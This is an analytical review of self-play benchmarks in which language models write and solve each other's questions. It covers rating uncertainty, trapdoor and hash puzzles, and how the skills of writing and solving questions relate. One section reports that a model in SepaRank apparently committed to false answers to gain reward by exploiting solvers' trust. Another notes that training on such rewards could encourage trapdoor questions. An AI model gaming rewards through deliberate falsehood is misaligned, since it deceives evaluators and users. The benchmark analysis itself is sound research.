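Xu and colleagues turn the intervals into a range of possible ranks by assuming the best and worst case for each model. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 1675 to 1807. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval lies entirely above it, so GPT-5.2's best possible rank is second. Five other models have intervals that reach above 1675, so its worst possible rank is sixth. Across the 19 models, the best and worst ranks are about five places apart on average. Ranks in the middle of the table are much less certain than those at the ends. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, could rank anywhere from fourth to 12th.

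Xu and colleagues go slightly too far in describing the top two and bottom four as unambiguous clusters. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps GPT-5.4's by nine points, and MiniMax M2.7 could belong in the bottom four. But the intervals are probably too wide, because every rating is relative to the anchor, Grok 4.1 Fast. If Grok happens to do badly in one of the random draws, all the other ratings rise together, which widens their intervals without making their order less certain. Counting how often Gemini finishes ahead of GPT-5.4 across the 10,000 draws would be more informative, and Marro and colleagues list such pairwise probabilities among their measures of stability.

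A few results can decide the ranking of closely matched models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards based on human votes. The intervals also exclude uncertainty about choices in the method, such as the penalty size and role weights.

### Adding a new model

In a full tournament, the number of duels grows roughly with the square of the number of models. The 18 entrants in The Token Games played 918 duels, six per pair, and 36 entrants on the same schedule would need 3,780. Adding one model to the original 18 would take only 108 duels, or about $280 at the average cost of a duel so far. Henniger and Poesia expect to use fewer opponents as the field grows, because the Bradley-Terry model can use shared opponents to compare two contestants that have never met.

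In MathDuels, a new model would attempt the 559 existing problems and write 30 new ones for the other 19 models. That makes about 1,130 attempts, and no earlier attempts need repeating. But the older models must remain available to attempt the new problems.

Choosing the problems well would further reduce the number needed to rate a new model as a solver. GPT-5.4 is almost certain to solve a problem rated 1624, so by the standard measure, its answer provides only about a tenth as much information as its answer to an evenly matched problem. Adaptive tests, such as those used for graduate admissions, therefore pick each question to suit the current estimate of a person's ability. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 172 language models on 22 benchmarks, in which this method recovered scores to within 2% using only 1% to 18% of the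 questions. Choosing problems this way doesn't help with rating the new model as a proposer, because other models still have to attempt the problems it writes.

Adding a new model usually changes the other models' ratings slightly. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, avoids this by comparing each new model only with a frozen set of 20 anchor models and never including two new models in the same calculation. A model's score therefore stays the same when others are added later. But a fixed set of opponents can become too easy, just as a fixed set of questions can. If a new model beat all 20 anchors every time, the Bradley-Terry model could show that it was better but not by how much.

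Ratings from different pools can't be compared if the pools share no members. In The Token Games, a rating of 1000 meant the level of Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, but by October it meant that of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 Pro was rated 1134 in February and GPT-5.5 was rated 1445 in October, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was 311 points better. The two pools have no model in common, except possibly one from DeepSeek. Several shared models would help to align the scales, but the duels had also grown from 10 rounds to 14, which by itself widens the gaps between ratings.

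### Is ability a single number?

All these methods assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That can fail when models have different strengths. Suppose A writes number theory puzzles that B can't solve, B writes text puzzles that C can't solve, and C writes logic puzzles that A can't solve. Each model might then beat its victim 80% of the time:

- A beats B.
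- B beats C.
- C beats A.

If all three pairs meet equally often, every model scores 50%, so they all get the same rating. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts a 50% score in every pairing and is wrong by 30 percentage points each time.

The problem is worse if one pairing is missing. If A and C never meet, the rating model puts A 241 points above B and B 241 points above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Leaving out A against B would instead put B first, and leaving out B against C would put C first, so first place depends only on which pairing is missing.

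Giving newcomers only a few opponents to save money carries this risk. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks contestants by their average chance of winning, even when preferences depend on a context it doesn't account for. In the paper's experiments, where some pairs were more common than others, the model's ranking differed from the ranking by average chance of winning in 107 of 153 conditions. The Token Games avoids this problem by using a full schedule, but its ratings can still give wrong predictions for particular pairs.

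The puzzles that Henniger and Poesia gave to three solvers outside the duels offer a direct test of the assumption. If difficulty and ability were single numbers, a set of puzzles that was much harder for one solver would be harder for the others too. These are the shares of two proposers' valid puzzles that each solver got right:

| Solver | GPT-5.5's puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzles |
|---|---|---|
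| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 21% | 22% |

GPT-5.5's and Gemini's puzzles were almost equally hard for Grok, differing by about 10 Elo points, but GPT-5.5's were about 250 points harder for Qwen. The order of the solvers also changes, since GPT-5.4 nano did better than Qwen on GPT-5.5's puzzles and worse on Gemini's. Each of these two differences between GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, although a few reversals are to be expected among 18 proposers. The contrast between Grok and Qwen is far too large to be chance. A solver's rating therefore depends partly on which models write the puzzles.

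## Can a proposer win without being the abler model?

The rating methods above treat a valid question that defeats a solver as evidence of the proposer's ability. But a question can be hard for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. "What number am I thinking of?" has a definite answer, would stump almost anyone, and takes no skill to ask. Han and colleagues raise this objection against contests in which a proposer scores by stumping its opponent. Several other kinds of question raise the same problem, and the four main protocols differ in which ones they leave room for:

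| Kind of question | The Token Games | MathDuels | Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | SepaRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Possible only by hiding the secret in a hash | The verifier can exclude it | Critics can call it ill-posed | Allowed, but earns nothing if every solver hedges |
| Trapdoor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but earns nothing if every solver hedges |
| Memorized constant | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
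| Ambiguous wording | Impossible, since the code is the question | The verifier can exclude it | Critics can call it ill-posed | Allowed |
| Answer-format trap | Possible | Rare, since a program compares values | Judges dismiss minor notation faults | Impossible, since answers are probabilities |
| False committed answer | Gives the opponent a point | The verifier can correct it | A successful critic removes the question | Costs nothing |

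### Secrets and trapdoors

The rules of The Token Games allow a proposer to ask a trapdoor question, which is easy only for someone who already knows the answer. For example, the proposer can pick a secret number and ask the solver to find it. The solver can read the function that checks its answer, so code that compares x with 7,341 would reveal the number. But the code can compare a hash of x with a stored hash instead. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input except to try candidates until one matches. The solver can submit a one-line search for the sandbox to run, which works if the secret is below 10,000 but would take far too long if it is a random thirty-digit number.

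MathDuels would also accept a trapdoor question, such as one asking for the smaller prime factor of a 400-digit number. The problem is well defined and its answer is a single number. If every solver fails, the verifier can still check the proposer's factor by division, so the problem would stay in and rank among the hardest in the tournament. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a correct pair of factors would survive the other models' criticism in the first stage. Marro and colleagues intend this stage to filter out unanswerable questions, but it only establishes that an answer exists and that other models can't fault it, not that anyone could find it from the question.

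Building a good trapdoor takes work, though. To hide a secret of its own, a proposer has to calculate the secret's hash, which takes thousands of small steps with a standard function. Proposers in The Token Games made multiplication errors, so they apparently couldn't run code while writing. Using a number that is already famous is easier. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a short puzzle that required finding a divisor of a large number. The intended divisor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a 39-digit prime. It is on the short, well-known list of Mersenne primes, so Grok might have found it by trying each one. A random prime of the same size would have prevented this.

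Xu and colleagues tested whether MathDuels problems are hard only because of long calculations. They had their four strongest proposers write problems for each other. Letting solvers run code lowered the error rate on the hardest version of the problems only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so they conclude that the difficulty lies in the mathematics. But trapdoor questions would also stay hard when solvers can run code, because code doesn't help anyone factor a large enough number.

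Xu and colleagues provide better evidence from a further run, in which they let the proposers use code as well. This would have made trapdoors much easier to build, but the error rate was 21.8%, so the proposers evidently built few of them. However, nobody had trained these models to win the tournament, and a model trained on that reward would have more incentive to build them.

### Memorized constants

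In GPT-5.5's Bitcoin puzzle, the function takes a whole number below 2³², attaches it to fixed data from Bitcoin's first block, hashes the result twice and compares it with a stored value. The code doesn't mention Bitcoin. A Python program would need more than an hour to try all 4.3 billion candidates, but Claude Opus 4.7 answered 2,083,236,893, the number in that block, and the round was a draw.

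Henniger and Poesia use this round to illustrate why such puzzles are usually a poor strategy, but their scoring does little to discourage proposers from trying them. A proposer loses only its turn if the opponent solves the puzzle, so it can ask about facts the opponent may not know, as long as it remembers them correctly itself. Proposers sometimes misremember, and GPT-5.5 gave away a point with a puzzle about elliptic curves, which are widely used in cryptography, because it got one digit of a 64-digit constant wrong.

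Other puzzles mix memory with reasoning. In one that GPT-5.5 wrote for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answer is a number about 3,000 digits long whose prime factors encode a 24-letter text. The number of times 2 divides it gives the first letter, the number of times 3 divides it gives the second, and so on. The puzzle's function shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet and feeds the result to a password-hashing function, whose output must match a stored value. That value comes from a worked example accompanying a published standard, where the password is "passwordPASSWORDpassword". Sonnet solved the puzzle, which meant working out the encoding and either recalling the example or guessing the password from the pattern of lowercase and capital letters that the code requires.

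None of the four protocols excludes questions like these. Asking for probabilities, as SepaRank does, doesn't remove the reward for them. If one of two solvers knows a fact and answers 0.99, and the other sensibly answers 0.5, the proposer earns 0.24. A benchmark might reasonably reward knowledge, since it is a kind of ability, but then a high proposer rating may partly reflect the model's memory for obscure facts its rivals don't know.

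### Ambiguous wording and stray formatting

A badly worded question can look difficult. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure of how much better skilled people do on a question than computers. It warns that ambiguous questions can inflate this measure, and corrects for this by accounting for disagreement among highly skilled people. Marro and colleagues doubt that people can keep distinguishing flawed questions from hard ones at the frontier. A problem may seem hard because it requires a new idea, leaves something out, or is impossible, and telling these apart can take nearly as much work as solving it. They also observe that making problems longer or more complex often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty.

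SepaRank does the opposite and rewards the proposer when solvers disagree. One proposer asked whether −2^2^3 equals −256 in standard notation. It does, because by convention the upper power is worked out first, giving 2⁸, and the minus sign is applied last. A solver that works out the powers from left to right gets −64. This question has a correct answer, but one with two equally good readings could split the solvers just as well, and hedging would protect only the solvers that noticed the ambiguity.

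Formatting can also decide a round. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a quine, a piece of code that produces its own text, of at most 50 characters and using only ten different characters. Claude Opus 4.8's answer failed because of a pair of backticks. The request presumably wasn't designed to cause this error, but a proposer could deliberately ask for answers full of quotation marks and other symbols that are easy to mangle. The proposer would risk making a similar error itself. GPT-5.5 lost a round because its own 49-character quine failed due to the way Python rewrites special characters inside text.

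A trick question can still be fair. In another round, Gemini asked GPT-4o for a string made only of letters that evaluates to itself in Python. The answer is "x", because the function names its input x. GPT-4o could have found this by reading the code carefully, whereas Claude had already done everything the quine puzzle asked. Removing stray formatting before running an answer would fix cases like Claude's without affecting puzzles like this one.

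### How much of The Token Games is codebreaking?

The October 2026 results suggest that hash and cipher puzzles matter a good deal. The three solvers outside the duels solved 72% of the valid puzzles they attempted, including 94% of those about manipulating digits. They solved only 45% of those with a cryptography label and 36% of those involving HMAC, a way to authenticate a message with a hash and a secret key. The two top-rated models rely heavily on the harder topics. Cryptography is GPT-5.5's most common label, appearing on 51% of its puzzles, and 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles have a hashing label.

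Most of these can't be perfect trapdoors, or solve rates would be close to zero. The solvers must often have found the answer another way, such as by searching a small set of possible inputs, using a published example, or undoing a homemade scrambling method step by step.

GPT-5.4's success also doesn't depend on hashing alone. The outside solvers solved only 23% of its valid puzzles. Even if they failed every puzzle labeled as hashing, they solved only about 45% of the rest, far below the 72% average. However, some of the rest may involve other kinds of cipher.

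Henniger and Poesia also had each proposer try to solve its own valid puzzles again in a fresh context, without its notes. Success shows that a puzzle can be solved from the code alone, at least by that model. Proposers succeeded 90% of the time overall, but GPT-5.4 succeeded only 83% of the time, even though it solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles.

These percentages include many easy puzzles that the opponent had solved too. Comparing two of the published counts isolates the puzzles that stumped the opponent:

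| Proposer | Valid puzzles | Stumped the opponent | Proposer solved these again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 670 | 431 | 332 (77%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 645 | 273 | 254 (93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 639 | 241 | 195 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 688 | 205 | 131 (64%) |
| All 18 entrants | 9,231 | 2,090 | 1,611 (77%) |

For the puzzles that earned points, the overall figure is 77%, not 90%, and GPT-5.4 is exactly average. It is also average on the puzzles its opponents solved, succeeding again about 93% of the time. Its total is low because a large share of its puzzles are hard.

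If only the puzzles in the last column had earned a point, GPT-5.4 would still have been the best proposer, but its lead over GPT-5.5 would have fallen from 158 stumps to 78. Because the two models are almost equally good at solving, this change could affect the gap of roughly 300 points between their match ratings. The order of the top two seems more reliable than the size of that gap.

About 5% of valid puzzles defeated both the opponent and the proposer on its second try. All of these puzzles were solvable, because the sandbox had already confirmed an answer to each. Henniger and Poesia note that they are concentrated among the strongest proposers' hardest puzzles, and find this consistent with real difficulty rather than unsolvability. The more serious alternative is that the proposer built the puzzle backwards from an answer it couldn't have found by working forwards, in which case it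 may have beaten a solver that was just as able.

A proposer's second attempt at its own puzzle doesn't show for certain whether the puzzle relies on a trick. The proposer may fail a puzzle that is merely difficult through bad luck. It may also solve a trick puzzle by remembering the same famous constant, or by guessing what the puzzle's author would have chosen and arriving at the same "random" secret.

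A better test would change the secret and keep the method. For a hash puzzle, a program could pick a new input at random, run it through the function and replace the old output with the new one. The original proposer and other models would then attempt the new version. If the puzzle depends on an insight, models that have the insight should still solve it. For example, raising the lower limit in Claude's square triangular puzzle changes the answer but not the method. If the Bitcoin puzzle used a new number and a matching hash, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 could recall the answer. If success rates fell sharply for every model, including the proposer, the original puzzle had depended on knowing or guessing the secret.

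An easier first step would be to compare how often proposers re-solve their own hash puzzles with how often they re-solve their other puzzles. Henniger and Poesia are releasing the puzzles with their topic labels, so the comparison may not require running any models.

### Committing to a false answer

SepaRank doesn't penalize a proposer for committing to a false answer, and its July 2026 results suggest that doing so can increase the proposer's reward. In the program games, 87% of the committed answers matched what the program returned. Questions with false commitments earned, on average, 2.4 times as much proposer reward as the others, which implies that they accounted for about a quarter of all proposer reward. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, also made false commitments most often, alternating between true and false ones on the same type of program. Claude Opus 4.8, which earned little as a proposer,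 committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time.

A lie can help the proposer only by changing what solvers expect. If a proposer with a record of lying asks whether 2 + 2 equals 4, three solvers might answer 0.95 while two expect another lie and answer 0.05. The proposer would then earn 0.78, even though every solver could answer the question. Han and colleagues suggest that false commitments may earn more through this kind of disagreement between trusting and suspicious solvers.

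Honest mistakes could also produce the pattern. At the low reasoning settings of these games, a proposer might get its own tricky program wrong, and so might some of the solvers. The program's difficulty would then explain both the false commitment and the large reward. GPT-5.5's alternation looks more deliberate. Comparing the rewards for its true and false commitments on the same type of program would help to distinguish mistakes from deliberate false commitments.

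Solvers have good reason to predict the proposer's committed answer instead of the truth, because their Brier score depends on that answer. If a solver is certain that a program returns 1 but thinks the proposer tells the truth only 87% of the time, its best answer is 0.87. In a further run, models could reason at length and see the pseudonym of the player who had written the current question. Kimi K2.7 noticed that one player had committed to "yes" both when asking whether the year was 2025 and when asking whether it was 2026, so it answered "yes" with certainty. Qwen3.7-Max faced a player that had committed to "no" on whether 2 + 2 equals 4, judged that player unpredictable, and answered 0.5.

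If every solver had responded as Qwen did, the player would have scored nothing, because lying at random earns points only when solvers disagree about how much to trust the proposer.

The correct answer to some questions depends only on which answer the proposer committed to. A player called Erin asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that Erin had committed to "no" on this question. The first is false, so the correct answer is "yes" if Erin committed to "no", and "no" if Erin committed to "yes". Erin's commitment is wrong either way, and a solver can only guess what it was.

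Han and colleagues argue that a proposer needs to understand other models' abilities and intentions to separate them, and that this understanding should correlate with general intelligence. Spotting a player's habits from its past commitments takes inference, but the score also depends on how willing a model is to deceive and how suspicious the others are. A model trained to be honest could therefore lose to one that reasons no better.

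For questions about programs, a simple remedy is to score solvers against what the program actually returns, which can be found by running it and requires no judgment. Questions in ordinary language have no such check, so the problem remains for them.

### Do models have an advantage against their own maker's models?

Models from one company may share training data and habits, which could make it easier for them to solve each other's puzzles. Henniger and Poesia tested this with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each proposer's puzzles are and how good each solver is. The odds of solving a puzzle were 1.03 times as high when both models came from the same company, a difference of about half a percentage point. They found no evidence of an advantage, since randomly shuffling the company labels produced differences at least this large 87% of the time (p = 0.87).

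The test could easily have missed a modest effect of sharing a maker. Only 23 of the 153 pairs of entrants share a maker, and 20 of those are either two OpenAI models or two Anthropic models. Based on the p-value, the true effect could be roughly six percentage points in either direction. An average across companies could also hide an advantage at one company and a disadvantage at another.

The result doesn't cover deliberate favoritism either. The prompts in The Token Games don't tell a model who its opponent is, so a proposer could deliberately favor a model from its own family only if it recognized that model from the puzzles it had written earlier. The null result would be weak evidence against favoritism in a benchmark that revealed the players' identities or used a contestant as a judge.

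### What can a designer do?

Limits on the question itself are easy to enforce. Han and colleagues allow programs of up to 8,000 characters and two seconds of processor time, and a program must return the same result when run twice, which stops a proposer from asking about a coin flip made at run time. But none of these limits prevents trapdoors, because multiplying two large primes takes a tiny fraction of a second. A designer could instead require answers to come from a range small enough for solvers to search with code, but that would also rule out good puzzles, such as the one about square triangular numbers.

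Banning functions has a similar weakness. SepaRank blocks 30 of Python's standard modules, and The Token Games could block the ones for hashing. But a proposer can write its own hash function with ordinary arithmetic, just as GPT-5.5 wrote the calculations for its elliptic-curve puzzle. A ban makes trapdoors harder to write and more prone to error, which may deter a proposer that loses a point for a wrong answer.

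SepaRank's separation reward protects against secrets that no solver knows, as long as all the solvers hedge. It doesn't help against facts that only some solvers have memorized, or against a proposer that gets solvers to disagree about its honesty.

Marro and colleagues rate proposing and solving separately, which limits how much a proposer's trick can distort the results. They warn that a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily a generally better model. In The Token Games, nearly all the differences in match rating come from proposing, so a trick that works affects the results much more.

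When each question goes to many solvers, as in MathDuels, the benchmark can give credit for a question only if at least one solver succeeds. An effective trapdoor would then earn no credit, but neither would a question that only the proposer is able enough to answer, which is the best evidence of ability a far superior model could offer. Letting the proposer earn the credit by solving its own question again would help, but it would need a fresh context and, if the question contains a secret, a new secret. It should also get several attempts, since a model sometimes fails a hard question that it can usually solve.

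## Is writing hard questions a different skill from answering them?

A benchmark would gain little from rating both roles if the best solvers were always the best proposers. Two of the main experiments seem to disagree about how closely the two skills are related. In The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia find that models that solve more puzzles also tend to win more rounds as proposers, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues call the two skills "partially decoupled" and point out that the best solver, GPT-5.4, isn't the best proposer.

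Xu and colleagues don't report a correlation, but their leaderboard gives both ratings for all 19 entrants. The rank correlation calculated from those ratings is 0.59.

### Comparing the two results

Part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.59 comes from how each benchmark measures proposing. The Token Games uses the share of all a model's puzzles that are valid and stump the opponent, so the score falls whenever a model commits to a wrong answer to its own puzzle. Getting that answer right takes solving ability, so the proposing score depends partly on how well the model solves. MathDuels drops faulty problems and corrects wrong answers where it can. If The Token Games also counted only valid puzzles, its correlation would be 0.72.

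The correlation also depends on the range of ability among the entrants, because a few models that are far behind in both roles can make it high even if the roles are only loosely related among the rest. In The Token Games, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder were the two worst solvers and stumped an opponent only five times between them. Without these two, the correlation is 0.61.

| Experiment and measure | Entrants | Rank correlation of solving and proposing |
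|---|---|---|
| The Token Games, all puzzles | 18 | 0.81 |
| The Token Games, valid puzzles only | 18 | 0.72 |
| The same, without GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 0.61 |
| MathDuels | 19 | 0.59 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | 8 | 0.69 |

By this measure, the two experiments closely agree. In both, the better solver in a random pair of entrants is also the better proposer about 72% of the time. Henniger and Poesia emphasize how often the two skills go together, while Xu and colleagues emphasize the exceptions.

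None of these correlations is precise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9 for the original figure from The Token Games and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for MathDuels, so even 0.81 and 0.59 could reflect the same underlying relationship. Two entrants also strongly affect the MathDuels figure. Grok 4.20 is seventh as a solver and last as a proposer, while Gemini 3 Flash at its low reasoning setting is last as a solver and eighth as a proposer. The correlation would be 0.79 without them, but excluding them would be unjustified because exceptions like these are the evidence that the skills differ.

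The correlation for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is based on the order of the models in Marro and colleagues' two published rankings. It is high mainly because the four stronger models beat the four weaker ones in both roles. Among the stronger four, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and Claude Opus 4.5 are the top two solvers, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are the top two proposers. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the best solvers are also the best proposers.

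### Too easy or too ambitious

In the October 2026 version of The Token Games, opponents solved 55.6% of the 12,852 puzzles. In another 28.2%, the proposer's own committed answer was wrong, and only 16.3% stumped the opponent. Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. They note that GPT-5.5 won 38.2% of its rounds as a proposer but solved 97.6% of its opponents' valid puzzles.

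This comparison is misleading because a proposer can win only if a solver fails. On valid puzzles, the average success rates of proposers and solvers must add up to 100%. If every model were a perfect solver, no proposer would win, however ingenious its puzzles. The proposers' low success rate is therefore partly due to how good the solvers are.

It is more revealing to look at how particular models fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 714 puzzles and stumped their opponents about equally often, but their failures were very different:

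| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Stumped the opponent | 95 (13%) | 83 (12%) |
| Opponent solved it | 602 (84%) | 261 (37%) |
| Wrong committed answer | 17 (2%) | 370 (52%) |

Sonnet mostly wrote puzzles that were too easy, and Gemini 3 Flash mostly wrote puzzles that it couldn't answer correctly. The puzzles Gemini did answer correctly were harder on average than Sonnet's. The opponent failed to solve 24% of them, compared with 14% of Sonnet's.

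Gemini 3 Flash evidently misjudged what it could work out reliably, since its prompt included a warning about a penalty for wrong answers. Weak solving ability alone doesn't explain this, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept to easy puzzles, was a slightly worse solver but rarely committed to a wrong answer.

Sonnet's low error rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge, because a model that always writes easy puzzles will rarely get its own answer wrong, whether or not it knows its limits. The four lowest error rates all belong to Anthropic models, so caution may be partly a habit from training.

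A proposer with a good sense of its own and its opponents' limits would choose puzzles that it could solve and they couldn't. One test is to compare how often a model solved its own valid puzzles again without its notes with how often its opponents solved them. GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its own puzzles, while its opponents solved 36%. Sonnet solved 92% of its own, and its opponents solved 86%. DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 77% of its own, while its opponents solved 85%. The gap between the two rates also depends on how good a solver the proposer is, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge.

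Both models made many more errors at low reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 got its own answer wrong two times out of three at low effort, compared with about one in ten at full effort, and Claude Opus 4.7's error rate rose from 4.9% to 17.5% at its low setting. A model that knew how much less it could check at a low setting would write simpler puzzles, but neither model simplified its puzzles enough to keep its error rate down.

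### What makes a problem hard

Xu and colleagues compare two MathDuels problems that GPT-5.2 wrote. One looks much harder than the other but turned out to be easier.

The harder-looking problem is about topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. It describes a space made by joining four spheres at a point, attaching a three-dimensional piece to them, making a cylinder from the result, and joining the cylinder's two ends with a twist. The task is to find the space's second homotopy group, which describes the different ways of wrapping a sphere inside it. Yet 17 of the 19 models got it right.

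Someone who knows the theory can ignore the twist, because it doesn't affect this group. That leaves the four spheres, which contribute four copies of the integers, and the attached piece, which imposes one relation on them. The answer is three copies of the integers and a group with two elements.

The other problem needs no advanced vocabulary. The task is to count the ways to color the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon red, blue and green, using each color four times and never giving neighbors the same color. Going around the polygon in one direction, each ordered pair of different colors, such as red followed by blue, must occur exactly twice. Rotations and reflections of the same coloring count as one. Only 11 of the 19 models got this right.

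The answer is 27, but the question gives little hint of how to find it. One way is to think of the colors as three towns, with a one-way road from each town to each of the others. A coloring is then a round trip that uses every road exactly twice. From here the steps are standard:

- A theorem about such trips gives 486 colorings if rotations and reflections count separately.
- The polygon has 24 symmetries. Doing nothing leaves all 486 colorings unchanged, a half-turn leaves 18 unchanged, and each of the six reflections through opposite corners leaves 24 unchanged. The other symmetries leave none.
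- The number of different colorings is the average of these counts, (486 + 18 + 6 × 24) / 24 = 27.

Xu and colleagues also observe that strong proposers write problems where the solver has to find the right approach before calculating, while weak ones write textbook exercises. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best proposer, asked how many groups of order 2024 satisfy a certain condition. (A group is an algebraic structure that can describe symmetries, and its order is its number of elements.) The solver first has to see that the condition reduces the problem to a short count over the five groups of order 8. The answer is 15, and 8 of the 19 models found it.

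Grok 4.20, the lowest-rated proposer, asked for the size of a number system built from a 91st root of 1. Standard formulas give 3 and 6 for its two parts, which multiply to give the answer, 18. Every model got this right. MiniMax M2.7, another weak proposer, asked whether a simple function is continuous, a yes-or-no question that a model would get right half the time by guessing.

These examples make the explanation plausible, but Xu and colleagues chose them knowing how many models had solved each one. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians who hadn't seen the results sorted the problems by whether the method was obvious, and fewer models had solved the ones with less obvious methods.

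A model can also write a sound problem without being able to solve it. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for the norm of an integration operator (the most it can enlarge a function) on functions whose average is zero. It gave 2/√(5π), but 15 of 17 other models correctly answered 1/π. Xu and colleagues take this to show that posing a coherent problem and solving it are distinct capabilities. That seems right, but a coherent problem isn't necessarily hard, and most of the solvers got this one right.

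### Two projects called BenchBench

Two unrelated projects from 2026, both called BenchBench, had models design whole tests instead of single questions. In March, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) published *BenchBench*, which began with four existing tests covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The researchers summarized each test's topics and terminology, then had models write new questions from the summaries, with quotas for topics, question formats and five levels of difficulty. There were nine sets of questions, including versions in Chinese and versions designed around images.

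Six models wrote questions for every set, and ten models answered them. Two more models did both for the English computer science set. Programs scored most of the answers, and a model judged the 22% that programs couldn't. Zheng and colleagues filtered out questions with problems such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key, which left 14,893 of the 16,669. Two people also checked 146 questions by hand. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five questions, but they agreed on only one of the five.

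Zheng and colleagues rate a proposer by how well its questions discriminate, which means how strongly getting a question right goes with doing well on the others. This is closer to a separation reward than to counting stumps. These are the overall results:

| Proposer | Average discrimination | Questions kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 89.1% |
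| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.213 | 92.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 85.9% |

Zheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.37 between a model's answering strength and its skill at designing tests, and conclude that test design is a distinct ability that researchers should measure directly. But the figure apparently comes from only six models. If the two skills were unrelated, a sample of six would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

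Their other main finding has a similar weakness. Proposers that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write less discriminating ones, with a Pearson correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many tests look hard because they are ambiguous or wrong. This is a reasonable concern, but the correlation is only about −0.15 among the five proposers other than GPT-5 mini.

The ranking of proposers also changed by subject. Qwen3-Next ranks last overall but wrote the most discriminating questions for the Chinese computer science set. If skill at designing tests is a single ability, these results don't measure it consistently.

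In May 2026, Rohit Krishnan set a more open-ended task, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*. He gave each model a report on existing benchmarks and asked it to invent a new benchmark that was solvable in practice but that the best models would fail. If a model didn't manage this, he showed it what had gone wrong and let it try again in further rounds.

Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its test, Reimbursement Forensics, presents a bundle of travel expenses that includes voided receipts and duplicates, and asks for the total to reimburse in cents. The other models failed in various ways:

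- GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the others' tests, but its own scenarios about policy and governance often turned into simple checklists.
- GPT-5.5 wrote tasks with procedural rules, and the weaker ones depended too much on exact answer formats or hidden labels.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most unusual ideas and separated the solvers, but its tasks could be brittle.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote good questions about freight and tariffs, but the best solvers still completed most of them.
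- Claude Opus wrote clean, readable problems in the style of a contest, which made them easier to solve.

Krishnan concludes that the leading solvers aren't the best creators. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a better creator than Claude Opus 4.6 but a worse solver. He says the project is at an early stage and wants to repeat it with more models. His post gives no solve rates, and one success among a handful of models could easily be luck. His descriptions of how the models failed are more useful. They resemble the split in The Token Games between puzzles that are too easy and puzzles that don't work.

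### A skill, a prompt or a scoring rule?

A model's standing as a proposer can depend heavily on the experiment. GPT-5.2 was the only success in Krishnan's project, the best of eight proposers in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and the third best of 19 in MathDuels. But 88 of the 90 puzzles it wrote in the February 2026 version of The Token Games were invalid. Grok 4.20 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, coming last as a proposer in MathDuels but seventh of 18 in The Token Games.

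The prompt or settings probably contributed to GPT-5.2's failure, because a model that can write hard, valid mathematics problems should be able to produce more than two valid puzzles out of 90. The failure may also be partly because writing a puzzle in code takes different skills from writing a mathematics problem.

Prompts affect how hard the questions are. In MathDuels, the full three-stage writing process produced about five times as many solver errors as a direct request to the same four models. This doesn't establish that a different prompt would change the ranking, because Xu and colleagues report only the combined errors, and all four models might benefit equally.

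Reasoning settings also matter, though not equally for every model. Xu and colleagues entered four models at both a high and a low setting. At the low setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 416 rating points in each role, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 680 as a solver and only 175 as a proposer. But these settings don't account for most of the mismatch between the two skills. Leaving out the low-setting versions would have raised the correlation between the two roles in MathDuels only from 0.59 to 0.65.

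The scoring rule explains some of the difference between benchmarks, as the drop from 0.81 to 0.72 shows. Each proposer in MathDuels also wrote only 30 problems, so its rating depends partly on chance, and chance variation in either rating makes the two skills look less related than they are. If each model wrote several hundred problems, the two ratings would probably be more strongly correlated.

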